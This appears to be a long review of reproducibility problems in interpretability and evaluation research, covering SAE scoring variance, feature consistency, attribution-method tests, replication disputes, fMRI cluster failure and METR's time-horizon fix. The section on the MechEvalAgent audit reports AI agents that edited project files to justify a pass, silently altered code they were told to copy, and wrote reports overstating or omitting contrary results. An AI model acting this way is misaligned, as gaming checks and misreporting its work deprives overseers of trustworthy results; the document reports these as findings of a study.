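The average simulation scores vary much more between draws than chance would explain. On Pythia-160M, the averages for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12, while the detection averages stayed between 0.61 and 0.63. A random draw should raise some features' scores and lower others', so with the reported spread, chance would typically shift the average over this experiment's 239 features by only about 0.02. Something must have changed for all the features at once, perhaps a shared set of test passages, or the scoring code may have a defect. The 50% attributed to the draw may therefore reflect this particular pipeline more than simulation scoring in general.

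Whatever its cause, this variation could easily produce a false ranking. The highest and lowest of the five draws from a single SAE differ by about 2.7 standard deviations. The largest difference between two types of SAE on Pythia-160M was 0.44 standard deviations, between the Matryoshka design (which trains nested groups of features) and a standard SAE on simulation. The same pair differed by 0.01 on fuzzing.

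Detection has a simpler problem, which is that each score is based on only 20 passages. Each passage is worth 0.05, and the standard deviation between features within a draw was only 0.05 to 0.06, so a typical gap between two features is about one passage. Using more passages would probably make the scores more reliable.

People who select individual features are affected most. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten top-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random lists of ten would, which for 239 features is 0.4 features on average. When only the wording changed, about nine of the top ten stayed the same for simulation and detection on Apertus-8B.

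The Pythia SAEs came from SAEBench, a public benchmark that compares SAEs on several measures, including interpretability. A researcher who has switched to a new scorer shouldn't compare its scores with a benchmark's old ones. Since these SAEs are public, it is better to download them and score them again with the new pipeline. The scores will still vary between draws, so van der Ben and colleagues recommend scoring with several draws before concluding anything about the SAEs.

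### Do two training runs find the same features?

An autointerpretability score is also specific to one trained SAE. If the developers train it again, they need to know which of the new features, if any, correspond to the old ones. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for this, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*.

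Each feature has a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The program pairs every vector $a_i$ in one SAE with exactly one vector $a'_j$ in the other, choosing the set of pairs $P$ that gives the highest average similarity:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{P} \sum_{(i,j) \in P} \frac{|a_i^\top a'_j|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_j\|}.$$

Despite the name, the sum uses the absolute cosine similarity. Suppose one SAE has the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other has (0, −2) and (0.8, 0.6). The best pairing matches (0, 1) with (0, −2), for a similarity of 1, and (1, 0) with (0.8, 0.6), for a similarity of 0.8. The mean is 0.9. The order of the features and the length and sign of their vectors don't affect the result.

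Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on activations from Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features each and three random seeds per type. The most consistent were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active per token, and BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens. TopK SAEs reached a consistency score of about 0.80. The BatchTopK score was still rising when training ended, so the order of the two could change with longer training.

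Similarity varied widely around the average. In two TopK SAEs, the rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. About one pair in six had a similarity below 0.58. A language model compared the explanations for the two features in a pair and rated their similarity 8.3 out of 10 when the similarity between the vectors was above 0.58, and between 1.7 and 4.1 when it was below. Those ratings come from only 20 pairs in each range of vector similarity.

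Delisle and Tan found far less agreement between seeds on GPT-2 than Song and colleagues did, but the two studies used different models and counted matches differently. Song and colleagues also chose the settings for each type of SAE to maximize PW-MCC. Their score of 0.80 therefore shows what consistency is attainable, and SAEs tuned for good reconstruction may well be less consistent.

Agreement between runs can be low even when both SAEs are good. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data with 80 true features. The SAEs matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. When an SAE has twice as many features as necessary, several can match the same true feature, and different runs end up with different selections. When the SAEs had the right number of features, agreement between runs was a good guide to whether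 they had found the true ones, but nobody knows the right number for a real language model.

Song and colleagues have also softened a theoretical claim. In a preprint, *Position* (2025), they argued that the training objective of TopK SAEs directly optimises for the conditions under which two runs must find the same features. In the published version, they point out that one of these conditions, which concerns the data, can't be checked on real activations, and they treat a high PW-MCC as evidence of approximate consistency only. The theorem's requirements are hard to meet even with toy data. For 16 features with three active at a time, it relies on a special set of 940,800 examples, while the experiment with those settings had 50,000. The softened claim doesn't affect the measured value of 0.80, which doesn't depend on the theorem.

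Low consistency makes it harder to tell what a bug fix has changed. If a researcher repairs a training script and retrains an SAE, many of the features may differ because of the new seed alone. To separate the two effects, the researcher would have to train several SAEs with the old code and several with the new, then check whether the two groups differ from each other more than the runs within each group do. The researcher also shouldn't carry over feature labels and scores from the old SAE without first matching its features to those of the new one.

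### Good reconstructions and worse predictions

Developers most often judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations, which can make training look finished while the features are still largely arbitrary. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports cases with limited training in which reconstruction appeared to have converged, but the similarity between features from different runs was within 1.5% of the baseline for random vectors. That baseline is above zero because each feature is matched with the best partner among thousands. Among 16,384 random vectors with the same dimension as Pythia-160M's activations, the closest to a given vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15.

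An SAE can also reconstruct activations well and still make the model's predictions worse. To test for this, researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. This measure can disagree with explained variance because a model may depend heavily on directions that vary little. Suppose activations have a variance of 1,000 along one axis and 1 along another, and the prediction depends only on the second. An SAE that reproduces the first axis and ignores the second explains 99.9% of the variance but loses all the information used for the prediction.

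The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* compares the two measures for the middle layers of two Pythia models. Each SAE could use eight features per token. The loss in the last row is the usual measure of the model's prediction error.

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (centred formula) | 0.807 | 0.961 |
| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
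| Variance per token | 226.7 | 4,131.1 |
| Increase in loss | 66% | 77% |

The SAE for the larger model has a much higher explained variance, although its squared errors are almost four times as large. Explained variance measures errors relative to how much the activations vary, and that model's activations vary 18 times as much. The difference in loss is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap and each SAE was trained only once.

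A later update to the blog added results from longer training. With 32 features per token and ten times as much training data, the increase in loss was 10% in the smaller model and 8% in the larger one, the reverse of the earlier order. The original difference between model sizes may therefore be largely due to undertrained SAEs. The longer runs still support the warning about explained variance. In Pythia-70M with eight features per token, five times as much training raised explained variance only from 0.807 to 0.863 but cut the increase in loss from 66% to 33%.

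Passing both tests isn't enough either. Among the SAEs that van der Ben and colleagues trained for Apertus-8B, the standard one has by far the lowest reconstruction error and preserves the model's predictions almost perfectly, scoring 0.99999 out of 1. It would rank first on either measure, but it hardly simplifies the activations, which is the purpose of training an SAE. The reported sparsity implies that about 4,100 of its 65,536 features are active on a typical token, compared with about 160 in the other two, while the activation vectors have only 4,096 entries.

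### Removing the pixels that matter

Before SAEs, researchers already had methods for scoring the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, by how much they contributed to the model's answer. A revised test has overturned a well-known ranking of these methods. To evaluate such a method, researchers can delete the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the model starts to fail. But the model may fail only because it wasn't trained on photographs with missing pixels.

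In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to solve this problem. The program

1. scores the pixels of every image in the dataset;
2. replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a neutral value;
3. trains a new model on the altered images;
4. measures that model's accuracy, which should be low if the method found the pixels that matter.

They found that many popular methods did no better than random scores. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues reproduced that result for three methods on three image datasets. With 90% of the pixels removed, retrained models were more accurate when the pixels were chosen using each method's scores than when they were chosen at random.

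They attribute this to the assumption behind ROAR that an image contains almost nothing useful for the task once its most important pixels are gone. But most of these methods also give negative scores to pixels that count against the answer, and ROAR removes pixels from the highest score down. Pixels with strongly negative scores therefore stay in the image, and they can be very informative.

A pixel that supports the right answer can get a negative score. Suppose a model gives "kite" and "aeroplane" equal raw scores, and a patch of the image then adds 1 to "kite" and 3 to "aeroplane". The probability of "kite" drops from 50% to 12%, so the patch gets a negative score for "kite". ROAR leaves it in place, and the retrained model can learn to recognise kites from the patch.

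Cai and colleagues tried two remedies. The first removes the pixels whose scores are largest in absolute value. In an example with integrated gradients, the averaging method behind EAP-IG, this lowered accuracy to 6% below random deletion, as expected if the scores were informative. The second keeps the highest-scoring pixels and removes the rest, so high accuracy now indicates a good method. They also replaced full retraining with brief training of only the model's last layer, which made the test about 100 times faster and kept it closer to the model under study.

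Their main measure combines the two remedies by taking the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the most important pixels and one for removing them. A larger area is better, and random scores would give an area of about 0.

| Model and dataset | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
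| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| SwinT, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Integrated gradients comes first in four of the five rows. With SwinT, it does little better than chance, so the revised test doesn't show that the method works in general. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gradients may be nearly flat along most of the path over which the method averages, or that the effects of interacting pixels cancel. For example, both gradients of the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ are zero along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both inputs get a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the points on the path raised the SwinT result to 30.1.

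The new ranking warrants caution for three reasons. Cai and colleagues expected, on theoretical grounds, that integrated gradients would do best, and they treat that result as support for their test. This is a weak argument if the test is meant to check whether the theory holds in practice. Integrated gradients may also have an advantage over methods that don't use a baseline, because it compares each image with a neutral baseline and the test fills deleted pixels with that same baseline. Finally, the pattern of kept pixels may itself reveal the class, for example by tracing the outline of a kite.

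ROAR computed what its designers intended, so the change is an estimator revision. The new test also has a different estimand: ROAR measures whether a method finds everything in the image that is useful for the task, while the revised test measures whether it finds what influenced this model. A method can fail the first and pass the second if the model ignored some of the useful pixels. Papers that cite the 2019 result as evidence that these methods are no better than guessing, or that used ROAR to choose between them, therefore need to be reconsidered. The old and new figures can't go into one table, because low accuracy is good in ROAR but bad when the program keeps the important pixels. Someone who relied on the old ranking would have to run the new test on their own model, because the SwinT results show that the order can change between models.

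## Attempts by others to repeat published results

When other researchers try to rerun a published analysis, they may find that the code is missing or does not run, or they may get a different number. They may also get the same number but find that it does not support the paper's conclusion. Missing code is not evidence that a result is wrong, but a conclusion that contradicts the reported number is wrong even if others can reproduce that number.

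### An automated audit of 30 projects

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) present MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that check interpretability research by running its code. They tested it on 30 projects. Ten are code repositories that people wrote for earlier papers, including ROME's. An AI research agent produced the other 20, of which ten repeat known studies, such as the search for the IOI circuit, and ten address open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

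MechEvalAgent receives a project's plan, code, data and report. Separate agents then

1. compare the plan, the code and the results with the report's conclusions;
2. run the code block by block and look for errors, wrong computations and redundant blocks;
3. repeat the experiment in a fresh session without access to the report, so that they can't copy its numbers;
4. compare the repeated results with the report, allowing a deviation of 5%;
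5. test whether the finding holds for a new model or new data.

Each agent fills in a checklist of passes and failures. Bai and colleagues ran the whole evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run.

| Check | Projects that failed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| At least one reproducibility check | 28 or more |
| At least one coherence check | 24 |
| Report gives error bars or a statistical test | 24 |
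| Code follows the plan | 7 |
| Report justifies its choices and conclusions | 7 |
| Effect is large enough to matter | 2 |

The failures in the first row are less serious than they sound, because a project fails on reproducibility if a single block of code raises an error or duplicates another block, and in the AI-written projects a later block often corrects the error. Human experts agreed with the verdicts on duplication in only 30% to 40% of cases. The any-of-three rule also increases false alarms. If each of ten checks wrongly fails a faultless project 3% of the time, the chance of at least one failure over three independent runs is $1 - 0.97^{30}$, or 60%. The finding on missing error bars is more reliable, because the figure is still 80% when a failure has to occur in two of the three runs. All 20 AI-written projects lacked error bars, compared with four of the ten human ones.

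The experts were three of the paper's authors. One of them checked each project by hand, using the same checklists. They recorded 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts hadn't recorded. The experts rated its explanations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but nobody outside the team checked how many of the 51 were real. Averages in the appendix imply about 137 extra issues rather than 51, so the two counts must follow different rules.

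Two of the human repositories had missing or broken code when Bai and colleagues accessed them in January 2026. The repository for Gandikota and colleagues' 2024 paper on erasing concepts from language models had no code for training the paper's probes or for its attacks on the edited models, so anyone checking those experiments would have to rewrite the code. In Prakash and colleagues' 2025 repository on how models track characters' beliefs, one notebook would not open because its file lacked a closing bracket, which is easy to fix.

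The clearest case of a number that changed came from a project by an AI research agent, which looked for the circuit that GPT-2 uses to turn phrases such as "Chief Executive Officer" into acronyms. The research agent evaluated the circuit by computing a correlation between logits, and reported 0.66. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in all three runs, well outside the 5% tolerance. The research agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, which its report didn't mention, while MechEvalAgent used the full dataset, as the instructions required.

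The human expert found nothing wrong with this project. The omission is a fault in the report, but the discrepancy is weak evidence against the circuit. If each example contributes one point to the correlation, a sample of 20 from data with a true correlation of 0.72 would typically give a correlation between about 0.4 and 0.9. Three runs that all give 0.72 make it unlikely that the discrepancy was a fluke of one run, but they don't make the circuit more credible, since they all used the same data.

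In the IOI project, the research agent recorded that its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, meaning that the circuit alone slightly favored the wrong name. The report nevertheless said that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published IOI result from its training data. In another project, removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. Rerunning the same code would confirm both numbers but would not reveal either mistake.

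Rerunning code exactly also reproduces its defects. The original ROME code would have reproduced its published scores along with its mixed-up keys, and Bai and colleagues don't say whether MechEvalAgent detected the mix-up. In early runs, the checking agents sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, and they occasionally altered code they had been told to copy exactly, without reporting the change. Bai and colleagues restricted access to the files and monitored changes. Still, when such an agent gets a different number from the published one, the gap needs a specific explanation, like the single line of code that Bai and colleagues found accounts for the gap in the acronyms result.

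### Steering Llama with public SAEs

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reported that SAEs find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and that researchers can steer the model by strengthening or weakening features while it writes. Outsiders have no access to that model's activations, so Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tried to repeat the results on Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). They used Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

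Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results. One feature in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences, ordered from unrelated to plainly about coffee. When they strengthened the feature with a coefficient of 2, the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" changed from a margarita to coffee. With a coefficient of −2, the model no longer mentioned coffee when continuing a sentence about a Brazilian crop at a Swedish breakfast.

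Other features behaved less well:

- A layer-29 feature with the label "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model wrote about a casket instead.
- A feature whose label mentions climate change was active on 97% of all tokens.
- Strengthening a tennis feature with a coefficient of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer. It took a coefficient of 2 to get tennis.
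- A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at a coefficient of 5, hot tea at 6, and faulty grammar at 8.

Labels were also a poor guide to which feature to use. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten words or phrases to match each label and measured how strongly each list activated all five features. The intended feature was the most active on only two of the five lists.

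These failures have different causes. The coffin feature responds to the letters "coff", and steering it affects words with those letters, so the feature is consistent but its label is wrong. The language model o4-mini wrote the labels. With a better label, the feature might be perfectly predictable, but it would represent a piece of spelling rather than a concept.

The soccer result may have little to do with tennis. The program chose each word partly at random, with a fixed random seed. If "baseball" and "soccer" were about equally likely, almost any small disturbance could switch one for the other. Repeating the test with many seeds, and with features unrelated to sport, would show how often such switches happen.

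Steering strengths are also hard to compare. Anthropic sets a feature to a multiple of its highest recorded activation. Ronge and colleagues say in the main text that their coefficient multiplies the feature's current output, but then steering could not affect an inactive feature, since any multiple of zero is zero. In the appendix, they say the coefficient multiplies the feature's vector, which fits the results better. If so, a coefficient of 5 adds the same amount whether the feature's usual activation is 1 or 50, which could partly explain why some features needed a coefficient of 2 and others 10 or more.

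Ronge and colleagues assume that different models learn similar features. Their successes make it less likely that Anthropic's demonstrations depended on something peculiar to Claude. It is harder to tell whether the failures would also occur in Claude, because the model, the SAE and the labels all differ. Anthropic's largest SAE had about 34 million features for a single layer, roughly a thousand times as many as each of the Llama SAEs, so it may separate concepts that a smaller one mixes together.

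Ronge and colleagues also picked their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their results. They argue that a few easily found failures are reason enough for concern if people want to use steering for safety. That seems right for anyone who plans to rely on a label without testing the feature. Their argument doesn't contradict Anthropic's narrower claim that many features are interpretable, and Anthropic had already written in 2023 that not all of them are. The demonstrations could be repeated, but they don't show that steering works reliably across features. To test that, researchers could draw features at random and count how many have the effects expected from their labels.

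### One set of SAEs, two sets of measurements

When two people measure the same SAEs, differences between models can't explain a disagreement. In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released the 12 SAEs for GPT-2 small described in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Another researcher, who had also trained and released SAEs, tested two of Bloom's SAEs with separate code. The loss in the table is the model's prediction error when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. Without an SAE, the loss is about 3.3.

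| | Layer 1, published | Layer 1, retest | Layer 7, published | Layer 7, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.33 | 5.95 | 3.45 | 4.29 |
| Variance explained | 98% | 92% | 93% | 82% |
| Active features per token | 14.7 | 17.5 | 57.3 | 65.4 |
| Features that are ever active | 83% | 54% | 100% | 95% |

The most worrying discrepancy was in the loss. The published figures imply that the layer-1 SAE does almost no harm to GPT-2's predictions, with a loss of 3.33, or a typical probability of 3.6% for the correct next token. The retest measured a loss of 5.95, which lowers that probability to 0.26% and would mean that the SAE severely damages the predictions.

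One difference arose because the second researcher had looked for active features in only 8,192 tokens. A feature that is active once in 10,000 tokens on average has a 44% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size, so the published figures for active features were probably more accurate.

The second researcher also read Bloom's code and found that it didn't subtract the mean when calculating the variance, the same omission as in the worked example with a mean of 10. Bloom confirmed the error and recalculated the figures for the same layers, but they hardly changed. The formula for explained variance doesn't affect the loss.

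Padding was a more plausible explanation, but Bloom's data contained little of it. Programs often add filler tokens to make texts equally long, and because filler is easy to predict, including it can make the loss look far too low. Bloom also recalculated the loss over more batches, in case he had reported it from one small batch where it happened to be low, but it stayed low. He also suspected that the retest used the wrong activations or a different dataset. The second researcher had already checked that two libraries gave the same activations, and then repeated the test on OpenWebText, Bloom's training data, where the layer-1 loss rose to 6.45.

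Bloom then tried the reverse and loaded one of the other researcher's SAEs into his own code, where it performed very badly. His code subtracted the decoder bias (a fixed vector that the decoder adds to every reconstruction) before running the encoder, and he thought the other code didn't. When he compensated for this, the results became reasonable, and he believed he had found the cause. But the other code also subtracted the bias. When Bloom tried his correction on all of the other researcher's SAEs for the same part of the model, it helped with only some of them, and he withdrew the explanation.

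A third researcher, Logan Riggs, found the cause of the disagreement. Bloom had evaluated the SAEs on texts of 128 tokens, while the retest used texts of any length. The SAEs performed much worse on tokens beyond the 128th. The second researcher reproduced Bloom's results after limiting the texts to 128 tokens.

The two researchers got different losses because they were unknowingly estimating different quantities, not because either had a bug. One measured the SAEs' performance on texts as long as those they were trained on, and the other measured their performance on texts in general. The published figure is correct for texts of the training length but badly misleading for someone who plans to use the SAEs on long documents. The researchers also resolved a disagreement over squared errors that arose mostly because they had divided by different constants.

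They did not establish why the SAEs failed on longer texts. The second researcher's SAEs, for a small Pythia model, didn't have this problem. Those SAEs had been trained on texts of varying lengths, and Pythia encodes positions by rotating vectors, while GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position. The second researcher thought that changing either the training text lengths or the position encoding would probably be enough to prevent the failure. Bloom planned to train on longer texts.

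The post's list of training settings omits the length of the texts. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, gives a context size of 128 on *0-RES-JB*, its current page for one of the 12 SAEs. If that number had appeared next to the original table, the second researcher might have found the difference within minutes.

### A cluster of nearly identical features

Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, trained SAEs on a public one-layer model to check Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 predecessor of the Claude study. He reproduced much of it, and six of the first eight ordinary features he looked at seemed interpretable. But for reasons nobody understands, about 60% of the SAE's 16,384 features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, compared with 7% in one of Anthropic's SAEs.

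Those rare features were almost the same feature. Besides its decoder vector, each SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active. For 97.5% of the rare features, the encoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average encoder vector. On one input, 95% of them were active at once. Their decoder vectors pointed in many different directions, and removing the whole cluster barely affected the model's predictions.

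Nanda trained a second SAE with another random seed and found the same encoder direction, with a similarity of 0.96. He took this as a sign that the direction reflected something real about the model, but couldn't work out what it meant. When he forced the encoder vectors away from it, a new cluster formed in a different direction.

Nanda also disclosed a bug that might have affected his results. Each decoder vector should have a length of 1. If its length doubles, the feature's activations can halve without changing the reconstruction, which halves the feature's sparsity penalty even though it is active just as often. His code removed the part of each update that pointed along the vector but did not reset the length afterwards. The vectors could still grow, because a step at right angles to a vector also lengthens it. A step of 0.1 increases a length of 1 to about 1.005, and these increases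 accumulate over many training steps.

One reader suggested that the rare features were dying. If a feature is useless, training pushes it to activate as rarely as possible, and all useless features might converge on the encoder direction that best achieves this. But the reader checked Nanda's SAE and found that the rare features didn't have the large negative biases one would expect of dying features.

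In February 2024, Anthropic offered an explanation that could account for this. Some of the model's neurons are only weakly active on any text. Anthropic's SAEs subtract the decoder bias from the activations before encoding them, which leaves each of these neurons with a nearly constant value $c_j$ that isn't zero. With encoder weights $w_j$, they contribute

$$\sum_j w_j c_j$$

to the feature's input on every token. If the weights have the opposite signs to the values, this sum is negative and works like a negative bias.

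Suppose there are two such neurons, with constant values of 0.2 and −0.1. Each training update that pushes a useless feature's activation down moves its weights a little in the direction (−0.2, 0.1). A feature that starts with weights of (0.03, 0.05) may end up at (−1.97, 1.05), and one that starts at (−0.04, 0.02) may end up at (−2.04, 1.02). The cosine similarity of the two final vectors is above 0.999. Useful features have similar weights on these two neurons, but they also have weights on other neurons, so they don't all look alike.

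According to this explanation, the cluster is a by-product of a sparsity penalty that makes features go dead before they become useful. The direction can recur across seeds because the same neurons are weakly active every time. Agreement between seeds therefore does not prove that a feature plays an important role in the model. Song and colleagues' consistency score would not have been misleading in this case, because it compares decoder vectors.

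Anthropic presented the explanation as a hypothesis and said, without giving figures, that it had confirmed some of the implications on larger models. Training an SAE without subtracting the bias would test the hypothesis directly, by showing whether the shared direction disappears. Nanda thought that a separate issue, the gap between 60% and 7%, might be due to his simpler way of resetting rare features. The number of features may also matter, since Anthropic has reported that most features end up in the cluster when an SAE is very wide.

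### What an unexplained mismatch can show

Before Riggs found the cause, the second researcher thought the bug was equally likely to be in Bloom's code or in the retest. Bloom thought it 80% likely that a simple bug would explain the difference. The cause was something else, although both researchers were experienced with SAEs and had each other's code.

A short calculation shows why a mismatch is weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose the original analysis has a 10% chance of containing a serious defect, the repeat a 20% chance, and there is a 30% chance that the two differ in some setting that nobody wrote down. If these are independent, and any one of them is enough to change the number, the probability of a mismatch is

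$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.496.$$

Given a mismatch, the probability that the original is defective is $0.1/0.496$, or about 20%. That is double the probability before the mismatch, but the original is still probably free of serious defects. If the two sides compare every setting and find no difference, the probability rises to $0.1/0.28$, or 36%. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why it is sensible to compare settings before accusing anyone of a bug. Google DeepMind's failure to reproduce the benefit of ghost grads would have been hard to interpret for the same reason, even if Anthropic's code had been free of bugs.

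An unexplained mismatch means that the published description is not enough to determine the number. How much that matters depends on what the number is for. A reader would think much the same of the acronym circuit whether the figure is 0.66 or 0.72, but would need to know whether the SAE's loss is 3.33 or 5.95 before using it.

Swapping parts between the two pipelines can narrow down the cause. The researchers who disagreed about GPT-2 exchanged SAEs, datasets and code, and each swap that left the gap in place ruled out a possible cause. The second researcher also proposed running the code that inserts the SAE's reconstructions, but giving it the original activations instead. The loss should then exactly match that of the unmodified model. If it doesn't, the evaluation code has an error.

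## Corrected estimators in brain imaging and AI capability measurement

Interpretability researchers who correct an error seldom say how many earlier results it affects, or show the old and new values side by side. Gupta and colleagues are an exception, having reported scores for ROME before and after the repair. Brain-imaging researchers have estimated how many papers relied on a faulty method, and METR and Epoch AI, which measure what AI models can do, have recomputed old scores after finding mistakes.

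### How many brain studies were affected?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of the brain called voxels. To find the areas that respond to a task, researchers run a statistical test on every voxel. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* points out that with 100,000 tests and a threshold of p < 0.001, about 100 voxels will pass by chance. For this reason, a dead salmon scanned by Bennett and colleagues seemed to respond until they corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from that salmon.

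The simplest correction treats voxels as independent and sets a much stricter threshold for each. According to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, this is far too conservative, because neighbouring voxels tend to vary together. Cluster inference takes this into account by setting a fairly loose threshold, such as p < 0.01, and joining neighbouring voxels that pass it into clusters. A formula then gives the size that chance clusters should exceed in only 5% of studies, and only larger clusters count as findings. The formula assumes a certain similarity between nearby voxels. If chance fluctuations in real scans spread further than assumed, large chance clusters are more common than the formula predicts, and the size limit is too low.

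Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested for false positives using scans of people at rest. They analysed the scans as if the people had been doing a task at certain times, and looked for brain areas that responded to it. Since there was no task, every response they found was a false positive. They ran 3 million such group analyses with the software packages SPM, FSL and AFNI, varying the threshold, the amount of smoothing and the timing of the imaginary task.

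A false positive should have turned up in 5% of the analyses. Tests on single voxels stayed below that, but cluster inference did not. With the loose threshold, the rate was sometimes above 50%, according to Stanford's Center for Reproducible Neuroscience, and it reached 90% for a common rule of thumb that accepts any cluster of at least 80 cubic millimetres. The press mostly quoted 70%. BrainFacts' *Are fMRI data analysis methods reliable* gives 10% to 20% as more typical of the common tests that look for a response in a single group. These rates are the share of studies with at least one false positive, not the share of reported clusters that are false, so a study with nine real clusters and one false one still counts.

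While testing AFNI, the team found a 15-year-old bug in the program that calculates its cluster-size limits. The program simulated too small an image, which made the limits too low. AFNI's developers fixed the bug in 2015, before the paper came out. The main cause of the high false-positive rates was the assumption about nearby voxels, so the solution was mostly to change the estimator. SPM and FSL also had high rates without this bug, although many news stories blamed the whole problem on a software flaw.

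The paper's opening summary said that the results called into question "some 40,000 fMRI studies", which was an estimate of the entire fMRI literature. "There is one number I regret: 40,000," Nichols wrote in a blog post quoted in Scientific American's *After Another Statistical Speed Bump*. Nichols recounts in NISOX's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) that the journal, PNAS, at first declined to print a correction because it would change an interpretation, not a fact, but agreed in August. The *Correction for "Cluster failure"* replaced the figure with "a number of fMRI studies" and limited the warning to weakly significant results.

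Nichols also made a better estimate. He started with the 40,000 papers, removed those without original data, and used surveys of the literature to estimate how many of the rest had corrected for multiple tests, how many of those had used cluster inference, and how many of those had chosen the loose threshold. He estimated that about 15,000 papers had used corrected cluster inference, about 3,500 of them with the loose threshold. Both numbers are rough because the surveys covered only a small part of the literature. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a survey of 241 studies, 41% of which reported no formal correction. Nichols's estimates leave out such papers because they made no correction that could be faulty, but their results may well be less reliable.

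Whether to use 3,500 or 15,000 depends on an unresolved disagreement about thresholds. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* argues that cluster inference fails only with a loose threshold, which would favour 3,500. Stanford's centre found seriously inflated error rates at stricter thresholds too, in which case all 15,000 could be affected to some degree. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster failure*, add that the error rates depend heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the scans, a setting that the 2016 study did not discuss.

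Nichols' estimate indicates the scale of the problem but doesn't identify which papers are wrong. According to the corrected text, researchers probably can't redo the problematic analyses because the field archived and shared so little of its data.

### METR's time horizons before and after a fix

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had kept its data and could recompute all its results. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours, though the model may need much less time.

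To estimate the horizon, METR has each model attempt about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the data. Until 3 March 2026, however, the program maximised

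$$10\,\ell(h, \beta) - \beta^2,$$

where $\ell$ measures the fit. The second term is a penalty on steep curves, so every curve came out a little too flat.

Flattening a curve moves the point where it crosses 50%, and the direction of the shift depends on where the data are. Suppose a strong model's data fix its success rate at 80% on two-hour tasks, and a weak model's data fix its rate at 20% on eight-minute tasks. The table shows the resulting 50% horizons.

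| | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.9$ (flatter) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 8 hours | 9.3 hours |
| Weak model | 2 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

The fix lowered the strongest models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less. This is probably because a model's horizon hardly moves when it has plenty of results on both sides of the crossing point, since the curve then tilts around that point. The tasks start at one second, so even weak models can do some of them. The strongest models are close to the long end of the range, where there are few tasks and none over 30 hours. The 80% horizons had generally been too low, and the fix changed those more for earlier models.

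January values therefore can't be compared with values from after the fix. Suppose METR estimated a time horizon of 10 hours for one model in January and 10 hours for a newer model in April, after the fix. If the fix lowers the January value to 8 hours, the newer model's time horizon is 25% longer, which is a little over a month of progress at one doubling every four months. Taking 20% off every January value wouldn't work, because the change differs from model to model. The measure's name doesn't distinguish the two sets of values either, since METR used "Time Horizon 1.1" both before and after the fix.

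METR recorded the correction in the dated log on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The entry is one sentence and doesn't give the size of the change. The post with the formulas followed on 20 March and includes a chart of every model's horizon under the old and new calculations. METR also publishes its analysis code and data, and still shows the results from its original, smaller set of tasks.
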